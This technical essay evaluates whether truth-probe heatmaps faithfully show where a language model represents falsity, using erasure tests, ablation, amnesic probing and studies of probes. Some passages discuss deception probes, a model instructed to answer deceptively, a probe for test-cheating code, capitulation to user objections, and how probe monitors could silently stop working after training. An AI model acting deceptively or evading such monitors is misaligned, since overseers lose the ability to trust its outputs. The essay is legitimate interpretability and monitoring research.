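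*Normalized AOPC* (2024) addresses a general form of this problem. It shows that a model's inner workings set upper and lower limits on its averaged erasure scores, so the same score can be good for one model and poor for another. It proposes rescaling each score between those limits, which usually take a lot of computation to find. They are easy to find for activation erasure on a mean-pooled linear probe, because sorting the tokens by score gives the best order. But the highlight already uses that order, so every such probe would get a perfect normalised score.

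A newer fix addresses differences in how much text each method removes. Some metrics use "soft" erasure, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score instead of removing a fixed set. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that this favors methods with high average scores, because they keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients about 18. Random scores also beat integrated gradients on soft sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089 (higher is better).

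Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. They repeat the comparison for shares from 5% to 95%. Under this fairer test, most methods beat random scores only when the share is above half. On one of their two language models, integrated gradients and random scores tie at 0.499 on the repaired version of comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model needs more context. Their test still blanks out words inside the model, so the altered input remains unnatural.

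### A protocol for probe highlights

A convincing test of a truth probe's highlights would combine fluent replacements with controls for everything else that an edit changes.

1. Fix the probe, its layer and the number of coloured tokens before looking at any results, and use texts from outside the training data. Measure changes in the pooled score before converting it to a probability, and divide them by the spread of that score across ordinary texts. Rescaling the probe then has no effect.

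2. Replace the highlighted word with one that makes the statement true, and run the language model again. The replacement should have the same number of tokens. If a new word added two extra tokens that scored 0.1 each, the average in the running example would fall from 1.0 to 0.8 even if the sentence were still just as false. For a highlighted punctuation mark, use another mark that fits.

3. Make placebo replacements in the same place. Changing "London" to "Madrid" leaves the sentence false, so the score should barely move. "Paris" is also a more probable word than "London", so a probe for improbable words would pass the previous step. Statements such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney", where the false answer is a common mistake, help to separate the two.

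4. Replace equally many uncoloured words, chosen at random but matched for length and position. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly matches the number of altered tokens across methods and in its random baseline. Position matters because an edit near the start can change almost every activation, while an edit to the last token changes only one. Report separately any edits that change the truth of the statement, such as "England" for "France", since they show how far the score depends on words that the highlight left plain.

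5. Run the test in reverse by starting with a true statement and introducing the error. In 100 pairs of sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed found that attribution scores identified the features that changed when they added a positive or negative clause, with an AUROC of 0.792. When they deleted a sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.520, close to guessing. A failure to find an effect after deletion is therefore weak evidence that the word didn't matter.

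6. Check that the edits did what they were supposed to do. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which tests probes with controlled edits and placebos, used two language models as judges. One accepted 88–97% of the placebo edits and the other only 44–72%, often because it thought a synonym had made the text less fluent or changed its meaning. People should inspect at least a sample.

7. Repeat everything with probes trained on different samples of the data, and report how much the results vary. For attention probes, vary the random starting point too.

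If a display showed each token's share of the score and the effect of replacing it, a reader could see how "London" and the full stop differ.

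## Whether an activation still stands for its token

A heatmap colours each word by the probe's score for the activation at that word's position, but that activation also contains information from earlier words. If it retains little information about the word itself, a red highlight on "London" may have little to do with "London". Usually it retains a good deal. The bigger problem is that a model often can't detect whether a word is wrong until it has processed later words, so the evidence of an error appears at positions after the error.

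### How words mix

Before the first layer, the vector for "London" in "The capital of France is London." depends only on the token and, in some models, its position. In the first layer, attention adds information from the earlier words, so the feedforward network's output can depend on "France" and "London" jointly. The vector at "France" also takes in information from "capital" in the first layer, so in the second layer that information can reach "London" either directly or through "France". After a dozen layers, there are far too many such routes to list.

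If each layer replaced a tenth of a token's vector with information from other positions, the token's own share would fall to 28% after 12 layers and 3% after 32.

A probe can still read a word that makes up only a small share of the activation. Suppose activations had just two numbers, one for the word and one for its context. "London" starts as (1, 0), and attention adds (0, 9) to give (1, 9). The word is now a tenth of the total, but the first number is still 1. A probe with direction (1, 0) would respond only to the word and one with direction (0, 1) only to the context, yet both would highlight "London". Real activations are messier, but they have thousands of numbers, which gives them room to keep word and context separate.

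### How much of the word survives

In *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019), Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured both quantities in BERT, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions. They trained a linear map from each activation back to the vector of its input token, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text. Even in the last layer, the closest match was the right token 93% of the time.

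They also used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to an activation. The token at the activation's own position contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of tokens were not the largest contributor to their own activation. The two-number example shows how both results can be true.

The 93% is less impressive than it looks because the search covered only the tokens in each text, 58 on average. Still, Brunner and colleagues were right to object to probing activations for properties of a word without checking how much of the word is left in them.

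Later results for models that read only forwards vary. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to pick each token out of the entire vocabulary. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, tokens were easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest to recover in roughly the middle half of the network. Recovery improved somewhat in later layers, then declined again near the end. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) reports almost the reverse for OPT, an older Meta model, in which tokens were most recoverable at intermediate layers. Since the pattern varies, a developer should run the check on the model and layer that the truth probe uses. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, for example, use layer 12 of 32, which is in the region where Rizwan and colleagues found tokens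 hardest to recover.

Names and long words are a special case. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained probes on two Llama models to recover the current token and its neighbours. Accuracy for the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars" or of a word that the tokenizer had split, but not at other tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole name or word. If so, a highlight on the last piece applies to all of it, and a display should colour every piece.

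*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that in standard models of this kind, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons in six models found no collisions. The activation at "London" therefore identifies the entire text up to and including "London". But the proof shows only that the activations differ, and the difference can be too small, or encoded too nonlinearly, for a linear probe to read.

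*Rep2Text* (2025) tested how much of a text a trained decoder can recover from one activation. With 16-token passages in Llama-3.1-8B, recovery from the last token worked best around layers 10 to 15. Bajwa and Poesio used layer 12, which is within that range, in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. A score at that layer could therefore reflect many things about the preceding words besides whether the last one is true.

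### Attention maps that survive shuffling

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) draw a harsher conclusion about token-level explanations. They looked for relations between words, such as "Labradoodle" and "dog", in maps of a model's attention weights. By the middle layers, the activations no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as the original token vectors. The maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores.

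The loss of alignment is weak evidence that activations have lost information about their tokens. Brunner and colleagues also found that activations in BERT drifted away from their input vectors after the fourth layer, but a trained linear map still recovered nearly all the tokens, so an activation can rotate without losing information. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either attention result, so it is hard to know how large the drop was or who judged the maps to be structured.

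Their results apply only partly to probes. Reading an attention map as showing that one word is related to another makes little sense if the positions no longer stand for words. But a truth probe's score can be a good measure of falsity even if the activation at "London" no longer resembles the word "London". Only the placement of the highlight on "London" would then be misleading.

The shuffling test applies better to probe highlights. A developer could shuffle a probe's token scores within an answer and ask readers whether the original or the shuffled heatmap looks right. If readers often chose the shuffled one, their approval of the original would be very weak evidence that it is faithful.

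### Full stops that sum up a clause

After their patching experiments, Marks and Tegmark took activations from the punctuation that ends a clause, because the truth of the clause can often be read there. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) had already described models summarising positive and negative sentiment at punctuation in the same way. Commas and full stops express no sentiment themselves, but their activations were sometimes at least as important to the model's answer as the phrases before them. The model relied on these activations more when the relevant phrase was further from the end of the prompt.

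In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) looked for the tokens that hold the most context by training a decoder to reconstruct all the preceding text from a single token's activations, combined across layers. The decoder reconstructed the text best from punctuation and words like "the", and worst from nouns. This held for every model they examined in the OPT, Phi and Llama families. So a probe that highlights a full stop is not necessarily faulty.

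Models vary greatly in how much they depend on these summaries. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions such as "Is Harry round?" from a few facts and rules, then set activations to zero in one layer at a time. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the model failed when they zeroed the full stops and question marks, and did well when they kept only those. The same was true of only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. The GPT-2 result depends heavily on the question mark, which in their example is the last token of the prompt, where a model would normally produce its answer.

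Swapping activations isolates the full stop better. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different prompt, then asked about the other prompt's facts. DeepSeek's answer fitted the other prompt just over 20% of the time in most layers, but around 60% at layer 4. The swap had little effect on Gemma at any layer. Marks and Tegmark likewise note that the summaries in their largest LLaMA model depended more on context. So a developer can't assume that a clause's verdict will be at its full stop just because it was there in another model.

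### With and without the full stop

Vicidomini (2026) shows in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* that ending a test sentence with a full stop changes what a probe measures. The experiments use pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", and read the activation at the last token, which is the full stop in both sentences. Without the full stop, the last tokens would be "star" and "planet", so the difference between the activations would include the difference between the two words.

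Vicidomini measured the effect on six small models. At layer 0, before any processing, the full stop gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as it must. Without the full stop, the average was 0.534. Removing the full stop had a larger effect on the lead of a full linear probe over a single axis, the main direction along which the true and false activations differed. That lead shrank from 0.094 to 0.016, so truth appeared to need only one direction. Vicidomini attributes this to the identity of the final word.

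That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The words alone barely separated true from false, with an AUROC of 0.534, so they can't account for a strong score by themselves. The full stop also doesn't fully remove the word's identity, since attention can carry it forward. But Marks and Tegmark offer some independent support for the explanation. When they used the final word instead of the punctuation, the activations sometimes clustered by word, with statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true.

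The colour on "London" in a heatmap may therefore partly reflect a fixed reaction to the word. A developer can remove that part by pairing each of two countries with each of two cities. The scores below are invented, and all come from the city's token position.

| | "London" | "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is … | 2.6 (false) | −1.6 (true) |
| The capital of England is … | 0.4 (true) | 2.2 (false) |

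Comparing the two cities after "France" gives a difference of 4.2, which looks like the effect of falsity. But in the second row, the false sentence leads by only 1.8. If each city and each country adds a fixed amount to the score, those amounts cancel when the developer adds the two false scores, subtracts the two true ones and halves the result:

(2.6 + 2.2 − (−1.6) − 0.4)/2 = 3.0

The effect of falsity is then 3.0, and the remaining 1.2 of the original difference comes from the probe's preference for "London" over "Paris". The same calculation works at the full stop. The calculation doesn't separate falsity from improbability, because both false endings are also unlikely.

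### Words that come too early

In "The human heart has two chambers", most readers would call "two" the wrong word, because the heart has four chambers. But the model processes "two" before "chambers", and the sentence could have ended with "two atria", which is true. Because attention doesn't extend to later tokens, the activation at "two" is identical in both sentences, and any probe, however good, must give it the same score in both. BERT doesn't have this problem because it reads in both directions, which is another reason not to apply results from it directly to chat models.

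At best, a score at "two" could estimate the chance that the sentence will turn out false. If the continuation were "chambers" 60% of the time and "atria" the other 40%, an ideal probe would score "two" at 0.6. That score could be a useful warning, but it would be wrong to read it as a judgement on a claim the text has not yet made. The limit also applies to text the model writes itself, because the activation at "two" doesn't depend on which word the model chooses next.

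Probes do classify statements too early, and without the caution of that ideal estimate. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* includes a case study of a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3-8B. The probe could abstain when a score fell outside the range typical of true or false statements, but in sentences about where cities are, it still gave confident classifications at words like "the", "city" and "of". When a question followed a false statement, the probe gave the statement's full stop a score of 0.39, which counted as false, and the final question mark 0.95, which counted as true.

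This probe was trained only on last tokens. A linear probe returns a number for any activation, but the training data included no neutral "of", so the score for one may not be meaningful. Anyone who trains a probe on last tokens and then uses it to colour a whole sentence takes the same risk.

An easy way to find such colours is to use a false sentence that differs from its true version only in the last word. Any colour before that word can't be a response to the mistake. A developer could report what fraction of a probe's highlights falls before the mistake.

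The remedy in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* is a method called sAwMIL, which learns from all the tokens in a statement instead of just the last. Three such probes look for signs of truth, of falsity and of neither. Each goes through three stages of training:

1. A first classifier treats the statement as a bag of tokens and assumes that at least one token in a positive bag carries the signal, without being told which.
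2. The highest-scoring tokens in those bags become positive examples, but only if they lie in the part of the statement that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples.
3. A second classifier learns from these token labels.

A final step combines the three probes into one verdict, which can be "neither" for statements about invented cities. In 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset (16 models, three datasets), sAwMIL classified statements better than a comparable classifier trained on last tokens. In the case study, it coloured only the words that completed the claim and left text uncoloured where no claim was made.

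The better classification is good evidence that the last token alone misses some of the signal. The tidier heatmaps are weaker evidence, because the second stage trains the probe to treat the early words as never carrying the signal. If the model did represent a growing suspicion at "two", sAwMIL would train the probe to leave the word uncoloured. Using the method also requires knowing where each claim is completed, which is easy in a template about cities but much harder in a long answer with several claims to a sentence. The tests covered only simple statements and models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters.

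### Two marks instead of one

A late highlight can be defended as showing where the model holds the information. If the evidence that the heart sentence is false first appears at "chambers" and is strongest at the full stop, a highlight there is faithful to the model's representation. It misleads only a reader who takes it to mark the word that needs correcting.

This defence seems right, but it means the display has to show two things. The next table gives invented scores for "The human heart has two chambers." The last column shows the score the full stop would get if someone changed the word and ran the model again.

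| Token | Score at its position | Change that makes the sentence true | Full stop's score after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| human | 0.0 | fish | −0.9 |
| two | 0.4 | four | −1.2 |
| chambers | 1.9 | atria | −0.8 |
| . | 2.5 | none | |

A display could underline the whole clause based on the probe's score at the end of the clause, and shade the words whose replacement lowers that score the most. The underline would show that the probe has detected signs of falsity somewhere in the clause. The shading would suggest where to look, and the replacement word could appear beside it to show what the correction would be.

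As with "France" and "London", more than one change would correct the sentence. People choose "two" because they assume the sentence is about the human heart, and that convention can't be derived from the activations or the replacements. A display could adopt it by leaving the subject of each sentence unchanged.

The extra runs are manageable if the display tests only the suspect clauses. If a long answer has two such clauses of ten words each, and each word gets five replacements, the model would have to process 100 altered passages. For models like Gemma, where the full stop may hold little information, the underline could use the highest score among the clause's last few tokens.

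When an answer appears word by word, the reader sees "two" before the model has processed "chambers". The display would then have to shade a word it had already shown without shading.

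## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the signal of falsity that the probe reads. Steering tests this by adding to the signal and checking whether the answers change. A complementary test removes the signal and checks whether the model loses any ability.

### Why readable information may go unused

Suppose an activation has two numbers, both higher for false statements, and later layers use only the first. A probe that puts all its weight on the second number could classify every statement correctly, even though that number has no effect on the model's output.

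Real models can come to hold information they don't use in many ways. The information may remain from an earlier layer that used it, or it may follow from other information the model keeps. For example, the nesting depth of a bracket sequence is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, so a probe can read depth from a model that keeps both counts, even if the model never uses depth. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that a probe could read depth from small transformers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67, but that removing depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder tests. However, interventions inside the attention component showed that the same directions help determine which earlier bracket the model attends to, so calling them unused would be too strong.

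Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard test, *Amnesic Probing*. They train a linear probe for some property, delete the directions it uses from the model's activations, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats always guessing the most common label. Then they continue running the model from the altered activations and measure how much its performance drops. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions.

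They applied the test to the last layer of BERT, which normally predicted about 94% of words correctly in this setting.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy before deletion | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
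| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83% | 94% | 94% |

Part of speech is the most convincing example of information that BERT uses. Erasing grammatical relations did more damage than erasing part of speech, but it required deleting 738 of the 768 available directions, and deleting 738 random ones did nearly as much. A probe could easily read phrase boundaries (guessing would score about 59%), but erasing them did no damage.

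Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had deleted too much. They gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered for every property in the table except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%.

In these tests, BERT could see the word it was predicting. With the word hidden, erasing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. The effect is small, but it means the same information can be useless for one task and slightly useful for another.

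### What remains after deleting one direction

Work on truth probes usually relies on a simpler operation, direction ablation. For a probe direction *w* scaled to length 1, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*

The formula subtracts the activation's component along *w*, which is given by the product *h*·*w*. If *h* = (3, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), the component is 2.6 and *h*′ = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along *w*. After the subtraction, the original probe gives every token the same score, its constant *b*.

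After ablation, a new probe may still read the label just as well. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with an activation that stores a label *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*). If the original probe uses the first copy, ablation leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the label from the second copy without any loss. The label is still in the activation whichever copy the model's later layers use, but the model's answers will collapse if those layers use the first copy and won't change if they use the second.

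Jiang found the same pattern in small models trained to track a running state, such as whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. After one ablation, refitted probes were within 0.02 of their original accuracy in 58 of 60 models. In a transformer that tracked bracket depth, the ablation reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, but the refitted probe still had perfect accuracy.

Repeating the deletion, as in amnesic probing, reversed some conclusions. On two of the three tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced task accuracy by at most 4.9%, which suggested that the models didn't use the information. Deleting up to 100 directions removed 78–98% of above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, while deleting as many random directions removed at most 3.9%. The test was less complete on two pretrained models of 130 and 160 million parameters,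 where refitted probes usually still beat chance after 256 deletions.

How far this applies to truth probes depends partly on how researchers found the direction. Jiang's probes were logistic regressions. If the direction is instead the difference of means, it points along (1, 1) in the (*y*, *y*) example, so ablating it deletes both copies. More generally, ablating the difference of means makes the averages of the two classes identical, and logistic regression can then do no better than give every text the same score. This guarantee covers only linear probes on the data used to compute the averages, so a nonlinear probe, or a linear probe on another topic, could still succeed.

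Jiang concludes that if a refitted probe can still recover the information, the size of the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model needed that information. For highlights, a large drop is still informative. The colours come from one direction, and if ablating it changes the answers while ablating comparable random directions doesn't, the model was using that direction, even if it had another copy of the information. A small drop tells us much less, because the model may have used the other copy.

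In a fine-tuned 12-layer Pythia model (layers numbered from 0), the bracket-depth probe was most accurate at layer 11, but ablation did the most damage at layer 7. Developers who choose the layer with the best AUROC may therefore be highlighting tokens using a signal that the model no longer depends on much at that layer.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues tested a truth direction in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which they instructed to answer deceptively. They gave the model factual statements, and it replied True or False to each. At layer 20, the direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Ablating the direction changed 18.1% of the model's answers.

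To find which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. Each feature contributes a term *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ, where *d*ᵢ is its fixed direction and *f*ᵢ is its non-negative activation in this text. To delete a feature, they subtracted its term from the model's activation and let the model continue.

They ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking uses the size of *w*·*d*ᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's. The second uses the gradient of the model's preference for True over False, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The rankings overlapped little, with only 22 features in the top 200 of both, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The next table compares sets of 16 features.

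| Features deleted | Answers changed | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings ("shared") | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed its score three times as much as the shared features, but half as many of the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues take this as evidence that a probe's weights alone don't show which features the model uses. The gap in answers changed was narrower when they ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, and an equal number that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%.

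The first row of the table is more favourable to highlights. The method that chose its features also considers how active each feature is, and deleting those features changed nearly as many answers as ablating the whole direction. Alignment ignores activity, so a feature can rank high even if it is almost never active. Token colours come from *w*·*h*, which depends on what is active in the text, so they are more like the first row than the third.

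A deletion might also change an answer just by damaging the model. Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked whether the outputs were still a valid True or False, and all of them were. This rules out gibberish but not subtler damage, since a model that answered False to everything would also pass. The random features are a stronger control. The size of the edit doesn't explain the results either, because deleting the most aligned features removed 13.9% of the activation's length, while deleting the shared ones removed only 5.7%.

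Among 800 statements, deleting the shared features changed 86 answers from True to False and four from False to True. When active, these features mostly push the model towards answering True, so deleting them pushes it towards False, whether or not the statement is true. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the deletion did not make the model honest.

The imbalance was also partly due to the model having initially answered True for 710 of the 800 statements, which left few False answers to change. Of the True answers, 12% changed, compared with 4% of the False answers.

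It also means the task was a weak test of whether the model uses a truth signal. If a model answers True nine times out of ten, its answers hardly distinguish true statements from false ones, even though a probe can separate them almost perfectly. Ablating a truth signal might change many more answers if the model were instructed to be accurate.

Deleting features tests a probe only if the autoencoder captures what the probe reads. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a probe for code that cheats its tests, but the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Deleting features had almost no effect on the original probe, so the team drew no causal conclusion.

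### A toxicity score that falls while the next word stays

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues traced which features of Gemma-2-2B raised a probe's score in each text and which raised the score of the model's most likely next word. They then deleted, in turn, the features that mattered only to the probe, those that mattered only to the next word, and those that mattered to both. They used 50 texts per concept.

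| Features deleted | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | | 41.9 | |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Next word only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Deleting about 190 features cut the toxicity probe's score by 60% without changing any next words. For truthfulness, the features the probe used were less separate from those the model used to predict the next word. The probe-only features accounted for less of the score, and deleting them changed a quarter of the next words. Most of the score depended on features that also supported the next word.

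Palit and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. The toxicity result replicated, but deleting the probe-only features for truthfulness had no measurable effect on the score. The truthfulness probe was right only 55.2% of the time at the layer they used, so there was very little signal to delete.

Their conclusion that "knowing and saying" rely on separate mechanisms goes too far. The experiment had no random features as a control, and sorting features by their estimated effect before deleting them makes some separation likely. More importantly, the word that follows a toxic sentence or a factual statement usually doesn't depend on whether the model has judged it toxic or false. It would be fairer to ask the model for that judgement, or give it a task that depends on it. The toxicity result shows that a model can represent something that doesn't affect its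 next word, but not that the representation would go unused in such a task.

### Detecting without controlling

If a probe direction were part of how a model produces errors, pushing the model's activations along that direction might correct some of those errors. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detection Without Correction* on seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to separate the models' right and wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. They then added the probe-derived direction to the activations at one layer, just before the answer began, at six strengths. This did not correct any wrong answers in any of the models.

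The score of zero is less decisive than it sounds because the test was very demanding. A model that doesn't know who won an election can't learn it from a push towards "correct". At best, it could admit that it doesn't know, which would have counted as a failure. The probes were also weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction plays no causal role or their single push was the wrong intervention. Li and colleagues had more success with LLaMA-7B when they shifted many selected attention components.

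Ablating a direction has reduced a related behaviour, at least in one model. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer because the user objects. They found usable directions in Qwen2.5-7B (AUROC 0.778) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.710). Ablating the direction at every layer made Qwen switch to a wrong answer 4.8 percentage points less often, a reduction of about a quarter. In Llama, the rate rose by 1.4 points, which is within the noise.

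Aamir and Bin Adil suggest that better probes find directions with more causal effect. This would be useful, since AUROC is much easier to measure than causal effect, but three ablated models are too few to show it. The third was a small Qwen model whose direction had failed their test of probe quality. Ablating that direction reduced switching by 2.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5.9-point reduction to a 2.1-point increase. That interval overlaps heavily with the one for the larger Qwen model, a reduction of 1.2 to 8.3 points.

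A defender of probes can reply that a monitor only needs high scores to accompany false statements reliably, whether or not the model uses the signal. In an example from Palit and colleagues, a harassment report quotes a toxic message and then describes what the platform did. The model may continue with the harmless word "removed", and its output doesn't show that it represented the message as toxic. A probe is useful here because it detects information that the next word doesn't depend on.

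The reply is right about flagging, but it has two costs. If only reliability matters, the probe has to compete with every other sign of error, including the probability the model gave to its own words. In the five larger models that Roy and colleagues tested, that simple measure of confidence detected wrong answers better than the probe did, for instance with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.66 in Pythia-6.9B. By the same argument, an overseer should then prefer colours based on word probabilities, which make no claim about what the model represents as false. (A probe can give a warning before the answer starts, but at that point there are no words to colour.)

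The other drawback is that an unused signal may be easier to lose. If the model's behaviour doesn't depend on it, further training could weaken or remove it without making the model worse at its tasks, and the monitor would stop working with no visible change in the answers. A signal the model relies on would be harder to remove, although Jiang's results suggest it could move to a direction that the old probe doesn't read.

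### Testing the highlighted positions

None of the deletions so far tests a highlight directly. They remove features or directions, whereas a highlight claims that particular positions matter.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, come closest. They showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. They scored its judgments with *d*′, which is 0 if the model approves wrong answers as often as right ones and rises as it gets better at telling them apart. The model's *d*′ was 1.17 on 1,000 questions.

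They then replaced the starting vectors of the answer's tokens with averages, which lowered *d*′ to 0.09. Next, they restored the original activation at one position and one layer at a time. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 recovered all of the lost performance. Restoring the line break after the answer at layer 30 recovered about 74%, and restoring the last token of the prompt at layer 35 recovered all of it. At two other positions after the answer, a probe could predict the model's verdict, but restoring the activation didn't help at any layer. A heatmap could colour those two positions because the information is there, but a reader would be wrong to think that the model was using it.

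Deleting activations gave a different result for the line break. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced its activation with an average, performance hardly changed at any layer. Replacing the activation of the answer's last token at layer 27 lowered *d*′ to 0.82, and replacing both lowered it to 0.31. The line break therefore carries information the model can use, but its contribution shows only when the information from the answer's last token is missing.

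These experiments replaced whole activations, which removes the identity of the answer as well as any judgement about it. Kumaran and colleagues also chose the positions by their role in the prompt rather than by a probe's scores. In an older experiment on film reviews, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* ablated only a sentiment direction. Ablating it at every position removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and ablation at the commas alone accounted for 36 of those 76 points. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent experiment that ablates a falsity direction at the positions a probe highlights.

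Such a test needs texts that contain both highlighted tokens and comparable unhighlighted ones. For example, the model could be given "The capital of France is London. The capital of Japan is Tokyo." and asked whether the passage contains a false statement. If the probe highlights "London" and the first full stop, "Tokyo" and the second full stop are good controls because they are the same kinds of token in the same kind of sentence. If the passage were only the sentence about France, every unhighlighted token would come before the highlighted ones, so a difference between them could be due to position alone.

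The ablation formula also needs a small change. Setting the component along *w* to zero isn't neutral if ordinary text has a different value. If true statements average 5 and false ones 7, a value of zero would look much more "true" than any real statement. Replacing the component with its average *m* over ordinary text avoids this:

*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ − (*h*ᵢ·*w* − *m*)*w*

Highlighted tokens would still get larger edits, because a high score means a large component along *w*. If "London" is 2.6 above the average and "Tokyo" only 0.3, the formula moves "London" almost nine times as far. A larger effect at "London" could be due only to the size of the edit. One control is to subtract 2.6*w* at "Tokyo" as well, which tests whether it matters which token is edited. Another is to move "London" the same distance in random directions, which tests whether the probe direction matters.

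The researcher also has to decide which layers to edit. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) ablates one direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers could otherwise restore it. This reduced the unwanted behaviour from 21 of 50 responses to 9 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction was a fair control because it changed the wording of most responses, but it preserved the behaviour. Edits to a highlighted token can also come too late. By the probe's layer, attention may already have copied the signal from "London" to the full stop or the question. Running the test over several ranges of layers would show at which layers each position matters.

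After the edit, the researcher should fit a new probe to the altered activations, both at the highlighted positions and at the end of the question. The researcher should also measure the change in log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no), which can reveal a shift too small to change the answer.

| New probe after the edit | Answer shifts more than in the controls | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Yes | The model uses the signal at the highlighted positions |
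| Fails | No | The model can answer without a linear signal there |
| Succeeds | Yes | The model uses this direction, although other copies remain |
| Succeeds | No | The test doesn't show whether the model uses the information |

The last result is quite likely for a logistic regression probe, given how often Jiang's refitted probes recovered. The next step would be to delete more directions at the same positions until a new probe fails, and to compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of random directions there.

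## Whether highlights fall on the false words, and what that proves

Ablating activations at highlighted positions is a demanding test, but researchers more often check whether the highlights fall on words that people or other models have labelled as wrong. Recent probes do well on this check, largely because they were trained on the same kind of labels. But the labels record factual errors, so a close match doesn't show whether the model itself represents those words as false.

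### Scoring a highlight against marked words

DeYoung and colleagues scored highlights in several ways against their annotators' marked words, known as rationales. If *H* is the set of highlighted tokens and *M* is the set of marked ones, then

precision = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*H*|

recall = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

intersection over union = |*H* ∩ *M*| / |*H* ∪ *M*|

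Suppose annotators mark "London" in "The capital of France is London." and a probe highlights "London" and the full stop. Precision is 0.5, recall is 1, token F1 is 0.67 and intersection over union is 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues count a highlighted passage as a match only if its intersection over union is above 0.5, so under that rule the probe missed the error. These measures favour probes that highlight the word a person would correct, and a probe that highlighted only the full stop would score zero on all of them, even if that is where the model encodes that the sentence is false.

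These numbers also depend on the cut-off above which a token counts as highlighted. The area under the precision-recall curve doesn't require choosing one, because it combines the results at every cut-off.

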